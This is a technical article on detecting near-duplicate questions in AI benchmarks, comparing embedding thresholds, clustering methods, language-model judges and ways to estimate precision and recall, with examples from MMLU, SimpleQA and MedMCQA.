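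A builder who has labelled pairs can measure which threshold works best. The 2025 study of semantic caching set its threshold at 0.80 because that value gave the highest F1 score on question pairs labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates) and recall (the share of real duplicates that are flagged). Benchmark builders rarely have such labels, and labels from another collection may reflect a looser definition of a duplicate.

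### Reviewing the most similar pairs first

*A bilingual benchmark for evaluating large language models* (Alkaoud, 2024) did not use a fixed threshold. The benchmark has Arabic and English questions from the verbal section of the General Aptitude Test, which universities in Saudi Arabia and other Arab countries use for admissions. The questions came from official material and unofficial guides, and some appeared several times with small differences.

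Alkaoud embedded each question by averaging the token vectors from BERT's last layer, then sorted all pairs of questions from most to least similar. Alkaoud reviewed the pairs in batches of 50, removing one copy of each duplicate, and stopped at the first batch with no duplicates.

This loop needs no cut-off, because only the order of the pairs matters. A person also checks every pair before anything is deleted. This helped with two questions that both asked for a pair of words related in the same way as "puncture" and "tire" but offered different options.

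The stopping rule is the weak point, because duplicates may remain further down the list after one clean batch of 50 pairs. Templated questions make this more likely. The 119 municipality questions in SimpleQA form 7,021 pairs, enough to fill 140 batches. If these pairs came first in the sorted list, the review would end after one batch and miss any reworded copies below them. Plain BERT adds to the risk because its embeddings did poorly in the *Sentence-BERT* tests of sentence similarity. It would be safer to continue through several clean batches and count each family of templated questions as one case.

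### Why a threshold does not carry over to another model

Published similarity thresholds vary widely. Haas and colleagues used 0.77, while Islam and colleagues used 0.90 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical range for finding semantic duplicates in training data. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, because different embedding models can give the same pair of items different similarity scores.

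Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured the difference for six common embedding models, using 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. After Tacheny rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, 24.5% of the pairs had a rating of at least 0.8. The table shows the results for three of the models at a cosine threshold of 0.8.

| Model | Pairs at 0.8 or above | Share of those that people also rated at least 0.8 |
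|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

All six models ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations with human ratings between 0.81 and 0.86. They differed mainly in the scale of their similarity scores. Training tends to crowd a model's embeddings into a narrow range of directions, to a degree that varies by model, so even unrelated texts have a fairly high cosine similarity. With gte-base, pairs with a similarity near 0.8 had an average human rating of only about 0.2.

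Tacheny corrects this by fitting a curve for each model that converts its cosine similarities into human ratings. The curve always rises, so it doesn't reverse the order of any two pairs. After this calibration, with a threshold of 0.8, people had rated between 79% and 86% of each model's accepted pairs at least 0.8. When Tacheny applied the same curves to two other collections of rated sentences, the models' converted scores still agreed with one another but no longer matched the human ratings. A builder would therefore have to calibrate on exam questions, using ratings of whether two questions ask for the same thing.

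SMART filtering avoids part of the problem by finding a new threshold for each model. When the Meta-led team repeated the search with two larger models, about 88% to 89% of the questions identified as similar were the same as before. Kjorvezir and colleagues instead set the threshold at a percentile of the distances between randomly chosen pairs, so it adjusts to each model's scale. But a percentile is a poor threshold for finding copies, because it flags a fixed share of the pairs however many copies there are. In MMLU, even the closest 1% would be almost a million pairs.

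A builder who changes the embedded text should check the threshold again, even if the model stays the same. In the Italian collection, adding the correct answer to the stem raised the number of pairs with a similarity of 0.7 or above by 15%, from 3,781 to 4,360.

### Joining pairs into groups

Applying the threshold produces a list of pairs, but a question may appear in several of them. The usual approach is to treat each item as a point and link any two whose similarity is above the threshold. Items connected by a chain of links form one group, called a connected component. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for web pages, groups its near-duplicate requests this way, although it uses TF-IDF instead of neural embeddings so that people can see why two requests were merged.

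Grouping items by connected components can put very different items in the same group, an effect called chaining. Suppose question A asks for a sign of scurvy, B asks for a sign and the treatment, and C asks for the treatment. The similarity threshold is 0.8, and A and B have a similarity of 0.85, as do B and C. A and C have a similarity of only 0.6, but all three questions end up in one group because B connects them.

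The two ends can be even further apart. If two links both have similarity s, the similarity between the ends can be as low as 2s² − 1, which is 0.445 for s = 0.85 and 0.805 for s = 0.95. A high threshold therefore limits how far apart the ends of a short chain can be, but each added link can increase the distance.

Albano and colleagues saw chaining on a large scale. At a threshold of 0.5, all but one of their 798 questions formed a single component. At 0.7, the largest component still had 614 questions, though these were clearly not all versions of the same question. When they compared the questions by word counts instead of embeddings, the largest component at 0.7 had only seven questions. The embedding model gave higher similarities, which produced many more links, and a few links between topics are enough to join large groups.

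They used community detection to split the large component into smaller groups for a person to inspect. This method divides a network into parts with many links inside them and few between them. But the questions in a group may share only a topic, so the method narrows the search without showing which questions are copies.

Hosseini and colleagues used a different algorithm, DBSCAN, on their medical questions. Its two main settings are eps and min_samples. Two items count as neighbours if the distance between them is at most eps. An item is a core item if at least min_samples items, including itself, lie within that distance of it. DBSCAN starts a cluster at a core item, adds all its neighbours, and then does the same for any neighbours that are also core items. Items it can't reach from a core item stay unclustered.

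DBSCAN allows chaining. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, the Python library Hosseini and colleagues used, eps does not limit the distance between two members of a cluster. In the scurvy example, with eps set to 0.2 and min_samples to 3, B is a core item and its cluster includes both A and C.

Hosseini and colleagues set eps to 0.25, which matches their similarity threshold of 0.75, and obtained 1,077 clusters from 1,298 questions. There are only 221 more questions than clusters, so most clusters must be single questions. The team doesn't state min_samples, but either it was 1 or they counted unclustered questions as clusters. With min_samples at 1 or 2, every item that has a neighbour is a core item, and the groups are the same as the connected components.

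A higher setting, such as scikit-learn's default of 5, leaves two copies unclustered if they have no other neighbours. If most duplicate groups are pairs, as they appear to be in the US reactor-operator question banks, a builder who keeps the default will miss most of the groups.

From each cluster, Hosseini and colleagues kept the medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. This removed 221 questions, or 17%. In the scurvy example, the medoid is B, whose distances to the others add up to 0.30, compared with 0.55 each for A and C.

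Some dataset builders don't form groups at all. The filter that Islam and colleagues used compares each question only with those already kept, so the result depends on the order of the questions. If it starts with A, it keeps A, discards B as too close to A, and keeps C. If it starts with B, it discards both A and C.

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026), a system that generates research questions for AI agents, removes this dependence on order. To keep as many questions as possible, its filter repeatedly deletes the question with the most near-duplicate neighbours until no two remaining questions have a similarity above 0.7.

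| Procedure | Questions kept from the chain A–B–C |
|---|---|
| Connected components, one item per group | one of the three |
| DBSCAN and medoid, with min_samples at 3 or less | B |
| One by one, starting with A | A and C |
| One by one, starting with B | B |
| Most neighbours removed first | A and C |

If all three questions were true copies and every pair's similarity was above the threshold, every procedure should leave one question. The procedures disagree only when some questions in a group are linked only through another question, as they are here. A large group whose members are not all similar to one another is therefore worth reviewing by hand.

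### Deciding what to keep

Builders most often keep one item from each group, but they differ on which one. Islam and colleagues kept the first, as did *CapProbe*. This is simple and repeatable, but the first copy may be the one with a typo or an outdated answer.

*CapProbe* also makes an exception for very similar questions with different correct answers, and keeps both. This preserves templated questions like those on scurvy and rickets, but it can also preserve mistakes, such as two copies of the same question with conflicting answer keys. A builder of exam benchmarks would do better to send such pairs to a reviewer.

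From each set of similar questions, Haas and colleagues chose at random among those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, or from the whole set if there were none. Favoring difficult questions leaves more room for future models to improve, but the filter changes the benchmark's difficulty as well as its redundancy.

This filtering barely changed the score of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted, rose from 54.3% to 54.4% after the embedding filter and stayed there after the TF-IDF filter. Choosing harder questions should lower the score, but removing similar ones could raise or lower it, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

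SMART filtering removes a random half of each cluster to preserve the mix of questions in the original dataset. This correctly reduces a pair of copies to one, but it reduces ten copies of the same question only to five, so that question still counts five times. The rule makes more sense for questions that are merely related, since deleting all but one of those would discard valid items.

*RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* labels groups of duplicate questions instead of deleting them, and also uses embeddings to look for slight rewordings. It keeps the copies partly because it was unclear which to delete and partly because they might reveal relationships between subjects. After a final manual check, duplicates in the validation and test sets were moved to the training set. This reduced the validation set from the planned 1,400 questions to 1,374, and the test set from 1,400 to 1,388.

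Labelling lets others undo or correct the decision. If a group turns out to contain two different questions, both are still in the dataset. Researchers can keep one item per group or weight each group as a single question when computing a score. However, anyone who ignores the labels will count the copies separately. A builder can reduce that risk by also publishing a filtered version.

### What SMART filtering removed

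The Meta-led team tested the SMART method on MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They removed similar questions, "contaminated" questions and all but a random tenth of "easy" questions. A question was easy if seven leading open models all answered it correctly with high confidence. It was contaminated if all seven chose the correct answer with high confidence when shown only the answer options.

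| Benchmark | Items | Similar | Easy | Contaminated | Removed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 12.57% | 64.41% | 3.45% | 68.92% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3.31% | 35.01% | 4.37% | 43.02% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 8.90% | 27.60% | 0.00% | 34.30% |

The categories overlap, and the totals include exact copies and a set of moral questions that the team dropped from MMLU at the start. The paper's text gives the share of MMLU questions classed as similar as 4.56%, but its table gives 3.31%.

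The method removes about half of each cluster, so the clusters must have contained roughly twice as many questions as it removed, or about a quarter of ARC, 18% of CommonsenseQA and 7% of MMLU. These figures are high for near-duplicates, especially in CommonsenseQA, where the team found no exact copies. Many of the questions were probably related without asking for the same thing. The team read 100 removed questions and judged 93 to be genuinely similar, which is a looser standard than being duplicates.

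Filtering hardly changed the ranking of models. The team ranked 29 models before and after filtering and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.951 for ARC, 0.978 for MMLU and 0.965 for CommonsenseQA. Ignoring ties, about 4 to 10 of the 406 pairs of models changed order on each benchmark.

Scores fell after the filtering. Qwen2-72B, the highest-scoring of the eleven models the team compares, dropped from 93.9% to 83.0% on ARC and from 84.1% to 74.3% on MMLU. But these drops don't measure the effect of removing similar questions, because the filter also removed a much larger number of easy questions. Removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its score unless the score was already 100%.

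The easy questions also help explain the stable rankings. Removing a question that every model answers correctly does not change their order, because each model loses one correct answer. The seven models that the team used to identify easy questions had, by definition, answered all of them correctly, and the other strong models probably answered most of them correctly too. To measure the effect of similar questions alone, the team would have had to score the models after removing only those questions from the benchmarks.

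Kjorvezir and colleagues selected questions by similarity alone and compared the rankings of 66 models. Their selections kept on average about 455 of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the rank correlation with the full set was 0.987. But their description of the method contradicts itself. They say they link similar questions and then select questions with no links between them, which would give a varied set. But their formula links questions whose distance is above the threshold, so selecting unlinked questions would give a set of similar ones. Removing more than half of the questions also goes far beyond removing copies, so the result is weak evidence of how deduplication affects a ranking.

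## Where cosine similarity errs, and how candidate pairs are checked

Cosine similarity can be high for questions with different answers, which causes false alarms, and low for questions that ask the same thing, which causes misses. The five pairs in the table, from Dammu and Alonso, show both errors. Each of the first four rows lists a question that is paired with "Is the battery on the iPhone 14 decent?". The cosine similarities come from Sentence-BERT, and the Jaccard similarities leave out common function words.

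| Question | Same question? | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery on the iPhone 14 is decent? | yes | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| How acceptable is the battery on the iPhone 14? | yes | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Does the iPhone 14 last long enough on a single charge? | nearly | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| How good is the battery on the best-selling smartphone? | only to someone who knows which phone that is | 0.12 | 0.80 |
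| "Why should I upgrade to iPhone 14?" against the same question with "When" | no | 1.0 | 0.968 |

No threshold sorts these pairs correctly. The "why" and "when" questions score higher than two versions of the battery question that differ only in word order. A threshold low enough to include the question about a single charge would also include the one about the best-selling phone.

### False alarms

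"Why should I upgrade?" and "When should I upgrade?" differ by only one word, but the first calls for reasons and the second for a date. Dammu and Alonso argue that sentence embeddings depend heavily on keywords, and that they separate questions on different topics well but often fail to separate questions on the same topic. Exam questions are especially prone to this problem because one exam may cover the cause, signs and treatment of the same disease.

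Questions that differ only in a number or a place are another likely source of false alarms. Dammu and Alonso give two examples from a public dataset of Quora question pairs. In one pair, the questions are about the best phone under 2,000 and under 15,000. In the other, they are about finding a solar panel installer in two California towns. The dataset correctly labels both pairs as different questions. The paper doesn't report cosine similarities for these pairs, so we don't know whether a similarity threshold would wrongly flag them as duplicates.

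Negation can change the answer while changing even less of the text. "Which of the following is a sign of scurvy?" and "Which of the following is not a sign of scurvy?" share eight of nine distinct words, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.89. The scurvy and rickets questions score 0.78, so any word-overlap threshold low enough to flag them as duplicates will also flag the negated pair. An embedding model may do better, but a builder should test the model in use.

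Sometimes two questions have the same stem but different answer options, as in the two "puncture" and "tire" questions that Alkaoud kept. One included "pierce: ear" among its options, and the other had four unrelated pairs, such as "gambler: winner". If a filter embeds only the stems, raising the threshold can't separate such questions.

Texts can also score as similar because they are of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for copies of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, and found many exact copies and a few reworded ones. Most of the other close matches were far easier puzzles of the same kind.

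Simple rules can catch some of these false alarms. A program can compare the digits, place names and negation words in each flagged pair, and send the pair to a reviewer if any of them differ. It can also compare the text of the correct answers, although matching answers are weak evidence that the questions are duplicates. Dammu and Alonso give the example of "No, it does not", which could correctly answer one question about a watch's batteries and another about a bike lock.

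### Misses

The question about a single charge contains neither "battery" nor any synonym of "decent". To connect it with the original, a reader has to know that a decent phone battery is one that lasts. Its similarity to the original is 0.74, below most thresholds that benchmark builders have used, including the 0.77 of *SimpleQA Verified*. The two questions are not quite equivalent, since a battery could last all day and still charge slowly. Human reviewers would often disagree about pairs this far apart.

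Methods that compare wording can completely miss a translated copy. In one example from Spiesberger and colleagues, the test item is to write a function that sorts a dictionary by value, and the matching training text is a few lines of Python under a comment with the same instruction in Chinese. They classified 2,350 confirmed duplicate pairs by form. Translations between human languages made up 1.6% of the pairs from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 1.0% of those from MBPP. Translations between programming languages made up 0.3% of the CodeForces pairs and 7.9% of the MBPP pairs.

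These shares show that an embedding search can find translated copies, but not how many it misses, because every classified pair came from the search. The embedding model was also multilingual, and a model trained mainly on English might find far fewer.

### Why most flagged pairs can be wrong

True copies are so rare among all possible pairs that even a very accurate filter can flag mostly wrong ones. The 14,042 test items of MMLU form about 98.6 million pairs. Suppose that 300 of these are true copies and that a filter finds 270 of them, for a recall of 90%. Suppose also that it wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the other pairs. That adds about 986 false alarms, so the precision is

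270 / (270 + 986) ≈ 0.21.

Almost four in five flagged pairs are false alarms. Deleting one item from each flagged pair without checking could remove up to 986 valid items, or 7% of the total, along with 270 copies. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the filter could raise only 30 false alarms, or about one in 3.3 million pairs.

A small benchmark produces far fewer false alarms. MedExQA's 965 items form 465,130 pairs, so the same false-alarm rate would produce about five false matches, which a person could check in minutes.

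False alarms cluster in families of similar questions. SimpleQA's 4,326 questions form about 9.4 million pairs, and in 7,021 of these, both questions are about Colombian municipalities. If all 7,021 exceeded the threshold, this family alone would produce a false-alarm rate of 75 in 100,000. But a reviewer who recognises the family can dismiss all its pairs together, so the number of flagged pairs can greatly overstate the work of checking them.

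### How often similar pairs are true duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of true duplicates changes with similarity. For each test item in MBPP and CodeForces, they took training examples from the 0.1% most similar to it and had a language model judge whether each pair was a semantic duplicate. Their measurement covers 128,408 pairs.

Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and was between 60% and 85% above 0.8. The estimates are least certain at the highest similarities because few pairs scored that high.

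Cosine similarity is useful for choosing which pairs to check, but a poor basis for deleting items automatically. Even above 0.8, between 15% and 40% of the pairs were not duplicates, and a cut-off of 0.8 would also have missed duplicates with lower similarities.

Checking only each problem's closest match would have missed most of the CodeForces problems that had a semantic duplicate. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, while 75.9% had a duplicate among their closest 100 matches.

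These percentages don't apply directly to exam questions because they come from one embedding model and from programming tasks, and they use a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two texts stated different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs were close restatements, paraphrases or translations. Under a stricter definition that counts only near-duplicates, the share of true copies would probably be lower at most similarity levels.

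### Checking candidates with a language model

People can check a few hundred candidate pairs, but Spiesberger and colleagues had far too many for that, so they used Gemini 3 Flash to classify how the two tasks in each pair were related. The categories included test tasks that reworded the training task and test tasks that were a special case of it. Both counted as duplication.

The team compared the judge's decisions with their own labels for 190 pairs:

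| Human label | Judge's error |
|---|---|
| Same task, in the same or different words | missed at most 4% |
| Test task is a special case, CodeForces | missed 30.4% |
| Test task is a special case, MBPP | missed 16.5% |
| Not a duplicate | wrongly accepted at most 5.5% |

The judge did well on pairs that state the same task, which matter most to someone cleaning a test set. It was much weaker on special cases, although the sample was small. The 30.4% is seven of 23 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 51%.

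If such a judge accepted 96% of the 270 true pairs in the MMLU example and 5.5% of the 986 false ones, about 259 true pairs and 54 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 21% to 83%, while recall would fall only from 90% to 86%. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on exam questions as on programming tasks. The judge can't replace the embedding filter, because it would wrongly accept about 5.4 million pairs if applied to all 98.6 million.

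Spiesberger and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, re-examine the pairs the first judge accepted. This can remove false alarms but can't recover duplicates that the first judge rejected.

A judge's decisions also depend on how its instructions define a duplicate. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The judge matched it with a training task, which is to find the largest sum of any consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm solves both once each 0 becomes +1 and each 1 becomes −1, but someone who can solve the list problem may not think of that step. The pair fits the team's definition of a duplicate, but the match would be a poor reason to delete the test question. A builder should ask the judge whether anyone who can answer one question can answer the other, and give it the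 options and correct answers as well as the stems.

A checker's reported precision depends on how common duplicates were in its test data. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a smaller model on the judge's labels for CodeForces and tested it on 512 pairs, of which 128 were duplicates. The model found 107 of the duplicates and wrongly flagged three of the other 384 pairs, for a precision of 97%. If only one pair in 1,000 were a duplicate, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10%. The test also treated the judge's labels as correct, so it measured agreement with the judge rather than with people.

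Dammu and Alonso tested a similar check on ordinary questions from Quora. They prompted FLAN-T5-XXL, an older open model from Google, to explain whether two questions were similar, then used a second prompt to extract its answer. The answers matched the Quora labels on 84.9% of pairs in one test set and 84.4% in another, without training on Quora data. Word overlap reached 69.5% on the first set, and the best model trained on Quora pairs reached 90.5% on the second.

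Some of the Quora labels are wrong, which limits what we can conclude from these differences. Dammu and Alonso also report no accuracy for a Sentence-BERT threshold on the same pairs, so they support their case against embeddings only with examples. An accuracy of 85% doesn't separate false alarms from misses, and a dataset builder needs that breakdown when true copies are rare.

### Adding known duplicates to test a filter

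A builder can test a filter by adding copies to a dataset and checking what happens to them. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) describes such a test for BenchHub, a collection that merges 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items. Users who want a set without near-duplicates can have BenchHub choose a varied sample. It embeds each question and uses t-SNE to place the questions on a two-dimensional map, where similar questions tend to lie close together. It then samples evenly across the map, so a crowded area contributes fewer questions than it would to a random sample.

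For the test, the BenchHub team started with 7,715 mathematics questions and chose ten at random. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce one identical copy and five near-duplicates of each, which added 60 items. BenchHub's samples contained at most one duplicate on average, even when large, while random samples of more than 1,250 questions often contained more than five.

This test shows that sampling evenly keeps most copies out of a sample. The method never decides whether two questions are duplicates, so the test can't measure its precision or recall in identifying copies. Sampling evenly also thins out any group of similar questions, including valid templated ones.

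The team also defined near-duplicates loosely. Some of the added items were paraphrases, but others had different numbers. Changing the numbers in a mathematics question usually changes the answer, so many dataset builders would want to keep the new question.

A dataset builder can test a similarity threshold by taking 50 items and writing a reworded copy and a translation of each, along with versions that change a number, a place or a negation. The share of true copies above the threshold estimates recall for each kind of copy, and the share of altered versions above it shows which changes lower the similarity score too little. If the filter flagged 45 of the 50 reworded copies, the estimated recall for rewording would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%.

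A test like this is reliable only if its copies resemble real duplicates. A language model asked to paraphrase a question may stay closer to the original than an examiner who rewrites it years later, which would make the filter look better than it is.

### When matching by wording is enough

Spiesberger and colleagues compared cosine similarity with several measures of shared wording, using duplicates that language models had generated for three benchmarks. In most cases, cosine similarity was better at separating the duplicates from other pairs. But for MBPP, they had told the model to make the wording completely different, which put the wording measures at a disadvantage.

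They also tested whether published filters would have removed the duplicates they found in Olmo 3's training data. These filters mostly look for shared runs of words or characters. No single filter caught more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and all of them together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The comparison favours embeddings because an embedding search found the pairs, so the test left out any copies that word matching could find but the search missed.

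One of the failed filters compared code using UniXcoder embeddings with a threshold of 0.8, and it caught only 0.2% of the MBPP pairs. Switching from word matching to embeddings therefore does not guarantee that a filter will find reworded copies, because the result also depends on the model and the threshold.

*Cookie-Bench* looks for duplicate requests by comparing only their wording. It first finds exact matches, then uses SimHash, which turns each text into a short string of bits so that texts that share many character sequences differ in few bits. Finally, it compares TF-IDF weights for short character sequences and merges requests with a cosine similarity above 0.85.

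The exact and SimHash stages reduced 1,000 requests to 965, and the TF-IDF stage reduced them to 964. The TF-IDF stage compares characters, although *Cookie-Bench* describes it as semantic. A request rewritten in mostly new words would score low, and a translated one would score lower still, which matters for a benchmark with requests in eight languages. The paper does not measure recall, so readers can't tell whether this stage removed only one request because there were few reworded copies or because it missed them.

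The tool runs on an ordinary processor without any outside service and gives the same result each time. It also records every merge, so a reviewer can find and undo a mistake.

Exact matching can be enough when copies arise because one dataset reuses another's records. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for overlap between collections of human ratings of image captions. They first counted a match only if the image's pixels and the caption's text were identical. They then recounted with a looser rule that accepted images whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.97 and captions with a character similarity above 0.9.

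The looser rule hardly changed the four largest overlaps. One rose from 50.2% to 51.1% of a test set, and the other three rose by 0.2 percentage points or less. Smaller overlaps grew much more in relative terms, with one rising from 2.2% to 3.8% and another from 0.1% to 1.3%. A looser search is worth running even if exact matching finds almost nothing. The looser rule's figures are upper bounds, because two different photographs can also pass the image threshold.

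The collections had shared images and captions directly, so most copies were identical. Zhang and colleagues were also not looking for reworded captions, since each rating belongs to a specific caption. Their result is therefore weak evidence about rewritten exam questions.

The right method for a benchmark builder depends on how the copies probably arose. Exact matching should find most copies that come from reused files or unchanged reprints. Edit distance or short character sequences can handle typing errors and mistakes in scanned text, if someone checks for changed numbers and negations. If writers have reworded or translated the questions, the builder needs embeddings and a check of each candidate pair. Adding a word-based filter takes little compute and can find pairs that embeddings miss, as it did for *SimpleQA Verified*.

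### Estimating precision and recall

Precision is easier to estimate than recall. The builder draws a random sample of the flagged pairs, labels them by hand and calculates the share that are true copies. If 43 of 200 sampled pairs were true copies, the estimated precision would be 21.5%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 27%. The labellers should not see the similarity scores, which could influence their decisions.

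Recall is harder to estimate because the missed copies are scattered among millions of unflagged pairs. In the MMLU example, the filter misses 30 true pairs out of about 98.6 million, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged pairs would almost certainly contain none of them.

The solution is to divide the pairs into bands of similarity and sample most heavily where copies are likely. In each band, the builder multiplies the share of true copies in the sample by the number of pairs in the band. The invented figures below continue the example, with a threshold of 0.90:

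| Similarity | Pairs in the band | Pairs labelled | True copies in the sample | Estimated true copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,056 | 192 | 20 | 110 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 12,000 | 400 | 1 | 30 |
| Below 0.85 | 98,568,605 | 0 | not measured | assumed to be 0 |

The two bands above the threshold contain an estimated 270 true copies among 1,256 pairs, so precision is about 21%. The estimated total number of true copies is 300, so recall is 90%.

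The recall figure is very uncertain because the estimate of 30 missed copies is based on only one true copy in the sample of 400 pairs. If the sample had contained none, the estimated recall would have been 100%, and with two it would have been 82%. Labelling more pairs just below the threshold would narrow this range. Any copies below 0.85 would lower the true recall, so the builder should report the figure as recall among pairs above 0.85.

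A word-based filter can provide a rough second estimate of the share of true pairs that the embedding filter finds. Suppose the word-based filter finds 120 true pairs, and 108 of them are among the 270 that the embedding filter found. The embedding filter has then found 90% of a set of pairs that was identified without it. This estimate will usually be too high, because copies that share many words are easier for both methods to find.

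## Duplicate explanations

The methods described so far compare questions and sometimes their answers. Some exam datasets also include an explanation for each answer, and several items can share the same explanation even if their questions all differ.

Datasets often include explanations because their sources do. Publishers of mock tests explain the answers so that candidates can learn from their mistakes, and benchmark builders collect these explanations along with the questions. Explanations are also useful for testing, since a model can choose the right option for a wrong reason. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reasoning behind a model's answers is hard to evaluate without reference explanations.

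*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a benchmark of 193,155 questions for postgraduate medical entrance exams in India. The questions come from past exams and from mock tests on websites and in books. Their explanations average 66 tokens, and the longest has 3,155.

### How several items get the same explanation

A copy of MedMCQA on Hugging Face displays 100 of the training questions with their explanations. Many explanations are textbook passages that cover more than the question asks. For example, one question asks which percentage corresponds to one standard deviation, and its explanation lists the values for one, two and three (68%, 95% and 99.7%), so an editor could attach the same text to a question about two standard deviations.

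Of the 100 explanations, 11 are empty and seven only restate the answer. One of the seven, "D i.e. All", would fit any question whose option D is "All of the above". A program that compares explanations without skipping the empty ones would also treat those 11 as copies of each other.

When a question is duplicated, its explanation can be duplicated too. Pal and colleagues removed duplicate questions and excluded questions from the development and test sets if their edit-distance similarity to another question was above 0.9. Both steps compared only the questions, so a reworded question could have stayed in the dataset with the same explanation as the original.

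Scraping errors are another possible cause. If a web page has no explanation for one question, a program that pairs questions and explanations by position may give that question the next one's explanation and shift all the later ones too. Nobody has documented this in MedMCQA, but its text has other processing errors. A user points out in a Hugging Face discussion of the dataset, *Multiple-choice questions have single answers ("cop")*, that the letters "rt" are often missing, so that "hypertension" becomes "hypeension".

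### How many explanations are duplicates

MedMCQA has 4,183 labelled questions for evaluation. Kim and colleagues, who built MedExQA partly because other benchmarks lacked explanations, report that nearly half of these questions have no explanation and that some of the explanations are duplicates. They do not say how many are duplicates.

The explanation lengths that Pal and colleagues report fit the first of these claims. Explanations average 67.5 tokens in the training set and 38.4 in the development set. If empty explanations count as zero tokens, and 11% are empty in the training set and 48% in the development set, then the remaining explanations average almost the same length in both sets, about 76 and 74 tokens. This is only indirect support, because the 11% comes from 100 questions and Pal and colleagues do not explain how they treated empty explanations.

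There appears to be no published count of the duplicate explanations. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) removed repeated questions from MedMCQA and counted repeated answers, but did not count repeated explanations. For *Medmarks* (2026), a physician reviewed a sample of the questions and answers, but not the explanations.

The dataset is public, so counting exact copies would be easy, but the missing letters would cause the count to leave out some copies. The 100 displayed questions include both "artery" and "aery", so two copies of the same passage may no longer match.

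### Using explanations to find duplicate questions

A shared explanation can reveal duplicates that a comparison of the questions would miss. If the scurvy question from the first section and its reworded copy had the same paragraph about vitamin C as their explanation, an exact match on the explanations would find the pair.

But different questions can also share an answer. For example, "No, it does not" answers both the question about the watch's batteries and the one about the bike lock. Dammu and Alonso therefore call answers, "especially generic ones", an ambiguous signal and advise against relying on them to detect duplicates.

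Medical exam questions often share answers. After removing exact duplicates and questions with options such as "all of the above", Mantha had 134,416 training questions with only 65,649 distinct answers. Of these questions, 64.5% had the same answer as at least one other, with an average of almost five questions per shared answer. Some may be reworded copies, but many different questions have the same drug or organ as their answer.

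Explanations are much longer than answers, which average 2.7 words, so two explanations are unlikely to match by chance. A match is still weak evidence of duplication if the text is a placeholder or a passage that covers several facts. The explanation about standard deviations would fit three templated questions with three different answers. A builder can reduce false matches by ignoring placeholders, requiring the correct answers to match too, and reading the remaining pairs. Nobody has measured what share of questions with matching explanations are true duplicates.

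Duplicate searches can also use answers together with questions. *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical benchmark, looked for duplicates by computing cosine similarity on TF-IDF weights for both the questions and the answers.

### Scoring a model's explanations

Researchers often score a model's explanation by its similarity to a reference. BLEU measures how many of the explanation's short word sequences also appear in the reference. Among the ROUGE measures, ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore uses embeddings to match each token in one text with the most similar token in the other.

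*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) defines ROUGE-1 as the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and the share of the reference's words that are in the model's text. This simplifies to

ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's text + words in the reference).

Suppose a model answers the scurvy question correctly and explains, "Without vitamin C, collagen weakens and the gums bleed." The reference is "Scurvy weakens collagen, so the gums bleed." The texts have nine and seven words and share five, so the score is 10/16, or 0.625. If the reference were instead the one for the rickets question ("Rickets softens growing bones, so the legs bow"), the only shared word would be "the". The score would fall to 2/17, or 0.118, even though the model's explanation is correct.

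Now suppose that the test has four other items and that the model scores 0.40 on each.

| Test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Five items with the right references | 0.445 |
| Scurvy item and its reference included four times | 0.513 |
| Scurvy item with the rickets reference | 0.344 |

The model gives the same explanations in all three cases. Repeating the scurvy item raises the average because the model does well on it, and would lower the average of a model that did badly on it.

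Sharing a textbook passage as the reference explanation also causes problems when the questions are different. If the passage has 150 words and a model gives a correct 20-word explanation using only words from the passage, its word-overlap F1 score is only 40/170, or 0.24. The same penalty for brevity applies to every item with that passage.

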